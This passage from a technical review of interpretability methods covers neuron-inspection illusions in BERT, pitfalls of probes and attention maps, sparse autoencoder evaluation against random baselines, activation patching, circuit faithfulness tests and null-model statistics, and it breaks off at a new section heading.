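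The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each group of sentences on its own would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for either a neuron or a random direction, which is a randomly weighted combination of all 768 neurons. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

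| Ten sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, since random sentences rarely produced them. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a shared pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources. That average is based on only 25 judged sets, which cover about six neurons if each neuron was judged on all four sources.

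Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Suppose each sentence is a point on a plane, and a neuron's activation is the point's horizontal position. In one dataset, questions about songs lie near (5, 1) and questions about mathematics near (2, 3). In another, sentences with dates lie near (5, 9) and descriptions of villages near (1, 8). The sentences that activate the neuron most are about songs in the first dataset and contain dates in the second. Both groups have an activation of about 5, although they are far apart vertically.

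Two conditions produce this effect. First, each dataset covers only a small part of all possible sentences and occupies its own region of BERT's representation space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using the 768 numbers that represent it. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a region tend to share a topic in any direction. This would also explain the patterns in random directions.

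The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours, and scored the match from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.026 for sets of sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both scores are close to zero.

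Some directions do keep their meaning across datasets. The study sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, but this is still far more than chance would produce in all four. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) therefore overstates the result when it calls the concepts from different datasets "entirely unrelated".

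Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word. It argues that its results may avoid the illusion because the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection.

Even varied top examples have limits. They show only what a neuron's highest activations have in common, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this is a correlation, not a cause. Lower activations can also have a different meaning. In an image network studied in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), moderate activations of one feature occurred with green courts and painted lines, and the highest with a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the top images would have concluded that the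 feature detects balls.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical gender, from the network's activations, so researchers don't have to read examples by eye. Using probes, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that neurons specialised in single words were more common in the lower layers, while those specialised in syntax were more common in the higher ones. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the network may never use.

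Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this on a multilingual version of BERT. They ranked its neurons in three ways for properties such as tense, number and gender. Two rankings came from probes, and the third compared each neuron's average activation for different values of the property, such as masculine and feminine words. One of the probe rankings was the best at finding small sets of neurons from which a classifier could read the property. But changing the activations of that ranking's top neurons usually affected the property in the network's output less than changing those ranked highest by the comparison of averages.

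How the neurons were changed mattered even more. For gender in Spanish, setting the 50 top-ranked neurons to zero caused errors in 1% of predictions, and none of these errors was the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same neurons in the direction of their average for the other gender produced the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of predictions. A researcher who only set neurons to zero would have concluded that they didn't matter. But the shift was large, up to eight times the difference between the averages for the two genders, so it may have created activations that never occur normally.

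### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

An attention map looks like an explanation because the weights are part of the calculation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on recurrent networks that classified texts, answered questions or compared sentences. Each network read a text in both directions, which gave a hidden state hₜ for each word, and based its prediction on a weighted average:

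h = Σ αₜhₜ

Here αₜ is the attention weight of word t. Jain and Wallace ran three main tests.

- They compared the weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting a word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with deletion.
- They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times without changing the hidden states. The prediction often barely moved.
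- They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01. They often found some that were almost completely different.

In one negative review, the network's attention fell mainly on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that emphasised "was" instead, and with them the network still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the same prediction.

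One possible explanation is that, in a network that reads in both directions, the hidden state at each word can contain information from the whole text. If every state contained the value 0.9, any set of attention weights would produce an average of 0.9. A line drawn to "waste" therefore shows that the network used the state at that word, but the information in that state may have come from other words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 for film reviews.

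Diabetes was the one clear exception. When a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had the disease, changing the attention usually changed the prediction. A few words in these notes identify diabetes almost with certainty, and other words can't replace them.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to compute the weights for every text with one learned rule. They also hadn't checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score on one news dataset only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded such datasets, arguing that attention doesn't explain a model's predictions when the task doesn't need it.

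They then trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. This was harder than altering the weights for one text at a time, but it still worked. On film reviews, the new network was as accurate as the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 0.69.

In their final test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that processed each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores.

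| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The classifier did better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do identify useful words. On both sets of film reviews, the classifier did worse with the alternative weights than with equal ones. But weights can help the classifier without being faithful to how the LSTM works. A doctor's list of words associated with diabetes might help just as much, though it would contain no information about the LSTM.

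The network trained to give the same outputs with a different attention map doesn't settle the question either. Each map may correctly describe its own network's calculation. As with f₁ and f₃ earlier, the question is whether two models with the same outputs should get the same explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

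### Attention in larger models and in signals

Research on large language models has since shown why a high weight can mean little. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the text's first token (a word or part of a word) often gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), although it carries little information. Such tokens are called attention sinks.

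Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, point out that a head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector computed from the token, and raw attention maps leave this vector out. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors are the single numbers 0.1 and 2. The first token adds 0.08 to the output and the second adds 0.4. The second therefore supplies 83% of the output with 20% of the attention. For longer vectors, the contribution also depends on direction:

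contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

A token whose vector points away from the output has a negative contribution, which an attention map can't show. Cunningham and Cirone compared four measures on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting the value vectors of selected tokens to zero. Contribution weights predicted the resulting damage best, and raw attention predicted it worst. The test favours measures that include the value vectors, because it removes those vectors. It also left out the sinks, which are the clearest cases of high attention with low contribution.

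In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation in small language models by 16% to 24%. Two models showed no effect, one showed signs of harm, and a fourth had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour more than it controls it. However, they confirmed the increase only for words five tokens apart, while they tested for effects at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

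Other recent results support attention as an explanation. *CVTA* (2026) introduces a model that predicts irregularly measured time series. Setting the three largest attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest made the predictions clearly worse, and *CVTA* takes this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The result does show that the weights affect the predictions, unlike many of those that Jain and Wallace shuffled. But removing large weights changes the weighted average more than removing small ones, so the predictions would get somewhat worse whatever the weights meant.

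How well attention reflects what a network relies on can differ between two uses of the same design. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studied detectors of faked voices. The correlation between attention and the measured effect of interventions was 0.62 in one setting and −0.28 in the other, which was not distinguishable from zero. The attention maps were equally stable in both settings, so their stability did not indicate whether attention matched the effect of interventions. After seven years of dispute, the evidence supports neither trusting nor rejecting attention maps in general, so each network has to be tested separately.

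### Reading signals by eye

Nearly all successful examples of inspection come from text or images. A reader can see where a quotation begins and notice at once that a coloured cell switches on there. The cell's value depends on everything the network has processed so far, but in text the likely causes are visible on the page. In an image, a viewer can likewise see the change from a tennis court to a ball.

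This check is much harder with signals. Some simple patterns are visible, such as the ramps in Lasko and colleagues' uric acid study, and a cardiologist could compare ten short stretches of a heartbeat. But nobody can look at ten excerpts from the intensive-care records described earlier, with their hundreds of channels, and see what they share. The common element might be a ratio between two channels or a change that began hours earlier. The excerpts might also share an irrelevant property, such as coming from the same patient or machine.

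Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained their networks on text and on heart signals from intensive care. They illustrated what the cells had learned from the text, but for the heart signals they reported only how well the networks predicted.

### From a picture to a hypothesis

Looking at neurons and attention maps can suggest an idea that nobody would otherwise have thought to test. Critics of the practice agree; Leavitt and Morcos, for example, call intuition "an indispensable first step" and object only to stopping there.

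*LSTMVis* (2016) presents a tool for inspecting an LSTM's hidden states. The paper trains an LSTM on artificial strings of brackets nested up to four levels deep. The hidden states changed mostly at the brackets, which suggested that they recorded the nesting level. Given a selected stretch at the fourth level, the tool found the cells that were active there and other passages with the same pattern. The matches were consistent with this idea. Because the nesting level is known at every position in this artificial language, a researcher could then count how often the cells' activity fails to match it.

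Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen such an idea in stages. "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network" can't be tested, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. We can check whether the network contains selective neurons, but many networks contain them without using them. A better hypothesis is that accuracy falls when the neurons are switched off. The strongest hypothesis specifies on which inputs accuracy falls and by how much, and is paired with a rival explanation, such as information spread over many neurons, that predicts a different result.

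A strong hypothesis about the quotation cell would be that resetting it in the middle of a quotation makes the network less likely to predict a closing quotation mark. Resetting it there should have a larger effect than resetting other cells, and resetting it outside quotations should change little. If the network spreads the information over many cells, resetting this one should make hardly any difference, even if the coloured text shows a clear pattern.

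## How can claims about a network's inside be measured and tested?

One test, called an intervention, is to reset the quotation cell and measure what changes. Another is to describe what the cell seems to track and check whether a reader who has only that description can predict where the cell will be active in new text. A researcher can also repeat the analysis on a null model, a network that can't contain the mechanism because its weights are random. If the null model does equally well, the result isn't evidence that training produced a quotation cell.

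Researchers have applied all of these tests to language models. Random networks have often done well on both description scores and intervention tests, so a good result is much weaker evidence without a null model for comparison.

### Scoring a description

Because one neuron can have several meanings, researchers often describe directions found by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned set:

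x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

An encoder calculates the weights z from x, and almost all of them are zero for any one token. A decoder holds the directions d. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x from few active directions, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 directions to reconstruct vectors of 2,304 numbers from a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. About 80 to 320 directions were active at a time.

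Nobody can read through that many directions, so a language model writes the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts in which a direction was most active and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate GPT-4o-mini saw only the description and predicted which of 100 texts activate the direction. Half of the texts did. The score is the share of correct predictions:

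score = (1/M) × Σ [ŷᵢ = yᵢ], summed over all M texts

Here yᵢ is 1 if text i activates the direction and 0 if it doesn't, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and the bracket is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model correctly classifies 44 of the 50 activating texts and misclassifies 6 of the other 50. It then classifies 44 + 44 = 88 of the 100 texts correctly, so the description scores 0.88, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

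The even split makes descriptions of rare directions look more precise than they are. If one text in 1,000 activates a direction, then about 100 of 100,000 ordinary texts will activate it. At the same error rates, the model would correctly flag 88 of these and wrongly flag about 12,000 others.

Fuzzing and simulation are two other ways to score a description. In fuzzing, the language model uses the description to predict whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the direction. In simulation, the oldest method, it predicts how active the direction is at each word, and the score depends on the correlation with the real values. All of these scores measure how well a description predicts the direction's activity, not whether the network uses the direction.

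### Random networks get good descriptions too

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several null models. One null model had Pythia's weights from before training. Another replaced each trained weight matrix with random weights of the same mean and variance, and a third did the same but kept the trained word embeddings. The researchers sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions of those directions by fuzzing.

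For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared. The method therefore doesn't score every network highly, but a network seems to need little more than a consistent representation of each word to score well, and random networks have that too.

The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones well.

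Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' directions were simpler than those of trained networks. They measured the entropy of each direction's activity over tokens, which is zero if all the activity falls on one token and grows as it spreads over more. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but was usually lower in random ones, which means many of the random networks' directions responded to only one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word 'river'" is easy to verify, so it can score as well as a description of an abstract idea.

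Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because the control with random embeddings also had high entropy. Still, entropy showed a difference between trained and random networks that the description scores did not.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can answer that a random network passes on much of the structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may describe that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones.

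### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each direction is active, were fixed at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at least 0.8.

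The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained autoencoder. Its descriptions scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90, and it captured 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. It also did as well on RAVEL, a benchmark of causal editing, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. In a typical RAVEL test, the researcher replaces some of the weights z for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

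The soft-frozen baseline is far from random, which weakens Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that random baselines match trained autoencoders. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. Training can add a lot of information within that limit, because a direction that turns 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

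The versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse on two measures, capturing only 58% and 60% of the variation and scoring about 0.6 on causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of directions had a description score above 0.7. These measures detect learning, though the frozen versions still scored higher than one might expect from random parts.

Probing was the weakest measure. It trains a classifier on the single direction that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews. At one setting, the fully trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

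Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true directions were known. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs captured about 67% of the variation, but one of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, found 99.9% of the directions.

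When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs captured 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the true directions, and the other three found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. TopK's success in the easier case shows that the task is possible. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

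### Do better descriptions mean more useful directions?

A direction can be used to steer a model by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. Adding a "cake" direction, for example, should make the model write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared each autoencoder's average description score with how well its directions steered the model.

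A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the steering score is 0.

Autoencoders with better descriptions tended to steer slightly better. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher description score also had the higher steering score, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 for the autoencoders with the fewest active directions and slightly negative for those with the most.

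Wang and colleagues then selected directions by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by an average of 53% over the best existing selection method. Among the selected directions, the correlation between steering and description scores disappeared. According to the paper's outline of its method, though, this correlation was calculated using the *gain* in steering from the selection. An autoencoder that already steered well had less room to improve, which could hide a real correlation.

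These correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they can't show whether the better-described directions within one autoencoder are more useful. They do suggest that anyone steering a model should test a direction's effect on the output instead of relying on its description.

### Swapping part of one run into another

The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

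An interchange intervention uses the same swap to test a specific account of how the network works. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task and guesses which part of the network holds one of the algorithm's variables. Suppose the model reads that two friends, first Juana and then Kristi, came across a mango in a bar, and it has to complete the next sentence, "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person. If the researcher copies in this variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". If the guess is right, the network should also output "Kristi" when the researcher copies in the matching part of its state from that sentence.

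Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching answers) / (number of swaps)

The right part of the state to swap is rarely a single neuron. Distributed alignment search therefore uses gradient descent to look for one or more directions that, when swapped, produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

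### When a swap creates the effect it measures

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between inputs A and B, but no later part of the network uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. The activation is (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, so the layer adds 0 to the output for both, and copying the whole activation from A into B doesn't change the output.

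Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patched activation is

B + (v·A − v·B) × v = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which changes the output. This number never differs between the inputs, but v combines it with one that does differ and has no effect on the output. The swap therefore wrongly makes v look like the place where the network stores the difference between A and B.

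The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about the mango. Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing, where a small change to a layer's weights can change a model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the fact.

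*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a simple check, comparing the effect of the learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state. In the example, copying the part along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), which changes the output by −1. The two diagonals have effects of +1 and −1, which add up to 0, the effect of the full swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up this way to a first approximation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

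In published results, distributed alignment search often has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. On the benchmark CausalGym, its median score is two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained the search to match the effect of changing the whole input, its effect at the network's last internal state fell close to that target in fourteen models. Interchange-intervention accuracy often fails to reveal this problem because it measures only whether the answer flips, not how far the output moves.

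Makelov and colleagues attribute the effect to a dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply and rejected the idea that these directions are illusions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics also allows another description, in which a layer contains two parts that both carry the information and normally cancel out. They think it unlikely that so many layers would contain such pairs. The swap alone can't show which description is correct, because both predict the same output.

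Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method either. They also used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names. This direction is in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between a transformer's layers, and further experiments on the known mechanism confirmed that the model uses it.

### Interventions that explain random networks

The learned directions above are linear, meaning each is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, but a network could encode a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the search can use any reversible function of the state.

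They prove that, under certain assumptions, such a function exists for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The main assumption is that each layer's state determines the input exactly. A flexible enough function can then compute the algorithm's variable from the state and write back whatever state produces the desired answer. Because the function does this computation, the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce each possible output.

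The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn this function from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn it for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a nonlinear function, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on held-out sentences about givers and receivers, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. They also aligned the algorithm, though less closely, with trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

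Linear functions passed this control much better. For the model with 410 million weights, they came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. Researchers could therefore accept only linear functions, but their conclusions would then depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't, and see no principled way to decide how complicated a function to allow.

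### Testing a circuit

Researchers also make claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of the connections between a transformer's attention heads and its other layers that is supposed to perform one task. To run the circuit alone, a researcher replaces everything that passes through the remaining connections with either zeros or values from an altered input. For example, if 1973 is changed to 1901 in "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the next number no longer has to be above 73.

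Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a circuit's faithfulness by how closely its performance matches that of the full model:

F = average of |s(model) − s(circuit)|ᵏ over the inputs, with k = 1 or 2

Here s is a task score, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If s is 3.5 for the model and 3.1 for the circuit, the value averaged for this input is 0.16 when k = 2. A lower average means a more faithful circuit.

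A single number doesn't show how good is good enough, so they turned three ideal properties into statistical tests.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. To learn what an unnecessary connection looks like, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure how little changes when they remove part of them again.

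They tested six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into a transformer's weights, so their true circuits are known.

| Task | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculate the proportion of x's | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continue a repeated sequence | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
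| Complete the documentation of a function | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name the receiver | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choose a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed were still far better than random ones. The two in GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for later years, and about 20% from the one for receivers, without making either much less faithful.

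Passing a test means only that the test found no violation, which can also happen when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests for equivalence and independence miss a real difference. The documentation circuit passed the minimality test, but they could still remove a few of its connections without harm.

Removing a circuit and measuring the damage can also mislead. For both tasks in GPT-2 small, replacing values throughout the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from altered inputs but not when they were zeros, so the results of removal tests inside a network depend on the replacement value, as they do when the tests are run on inputs.

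### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a huge number of locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems.

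The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a BERT model with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model and tested whether its activations correlated with whether each review was positive. Several activation patterns did at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. This is expected, since about 12 of 240 unrelated patterns would pass by chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove such results.

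A correction doesn't explain the second finding, which was that a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Random layers still pass on information about the words in a sentence, and words like "awful" reveal its sentiment. The paper therefore compares the trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

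Here B is the number of random networks. With B = 20, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 random networks are enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper reports this test with 100 random networks on three tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task used a Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The trained word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

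These results show how much of the information about sentiment or grammar in BERT's layers was already available from the words. They don't mean that most of the layers lack that information. The right null model depends on the claim. Random layers with trained embeddings test what the later layers add, and a partly trained network tests what further training adds.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

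*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility.

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher tested many things without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
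- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a probe shows that sentiment is readable from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem because better statistics can't remove it. It traces the problem to two causes.

Underspecification means that too many explanations fit the observations, as when many different probes fit the same activations. It mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by using only simple probes.

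Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects causal methods. Suppose components A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output equal to X, so a circuit with only A is perfectly faithful. A circuit with only B is equally faithful and equally small, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help to choose between them.

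More interventions help here. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts every such result. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network, where backup mechanisms may work only in certain contexts, is an unsolved problem.

The paper recommends a reporting procedure:

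1. Define the behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions the explanation should answer, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains with the chosen explanation.
3. Determine whether the evidence supports one explanation or several. If several fit, report them all.
4. Give the uncertainty, for example across seeds, datasets and settings.
5. Compare the result with suitable null models.
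6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or about a mechanism, and which alternatives remain.

Much of this procedure takes little compute. A random rotation of one layer's activations needs no retraining, and researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. The procedure isn't meant for exploratory work that only looks for hypotheses.

The paper also answers several objections. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, but many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are themselves statistical controls. Others believe that each network implements one true algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles it out, so they can't ignore non-identifiability. A third group judges an explanation only by its usefulness, but a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it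 lacks a null model.

### Known mechanisms and testable claims

A null model shows whether a method finds something where nothing exists. Researchers can also test whether a method finds a mechanism that is there by applying it to a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr provides such networks, and both of its circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests. Korznikov and colleagues test sparse autoencoders in a similar way with artificial activations, though these leave out the correlations between concepts in real models. A newer benchmark, SynthSAEBench, includes those correlations.

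CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB are benchmarks for trained language models that rank methods by whether an intervention produces the expected change in the output. The expected answer is known, but the mechanism that normally produces it isn't, so a direction that activates a dormant pathway can score well. All three benchmarks also report the effect of swapping the whole state, which can be used to detect scores that are too high.

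*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) proposed three standards for claims about a network's inside. The claims should be falsifiable, meaning some experiment could prove them wrong; reproducible, meaning they hold across repeated runs and for new kinds of input; and predictive, meaning they can reveal failures before anyone has observed them.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive. Attention maps meet none of these standards. Probes are reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on expert-defined concepts, are falsifiable but not predictive. Sparse autoencoders are not reproducible, and only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The rating for probes is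 generous, because a probe can reproduce the same misleading result on a random network.

The low rating for sparse autoencoders reflects their dependence on training data. In one case, a direction for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. But Lee and colleagues also describe a project called Sieve, which improved a model's performance on programming tasks that required regular expressions (a notation for searching text) by strengthening directions related to them.

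They illustrate the three standards with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a neuron causes the masculine form, and in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could represent either the profession or the gender, and tests on similar data can't distinguish these possibilities. If a sentence identifies the doctor as a woman, a neuron that represents the profession will still be active and push the model towards "el", while one that represents the male gender will stay inactive.

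## Can a sequence model be made exactly readable?

An ordinary recurrent network passes each new hidden state through nonlinear functions, so its output isn't a simple sum of contributions from the inputs. Some researchers remove these functions or add up the hidden states in an easily understood way. Like input-cell attention, these designs require training a new network, so they can't explain one already in use. Other researchers extract a simpler model from a network that is already trained.

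### A network without nonlinear functions

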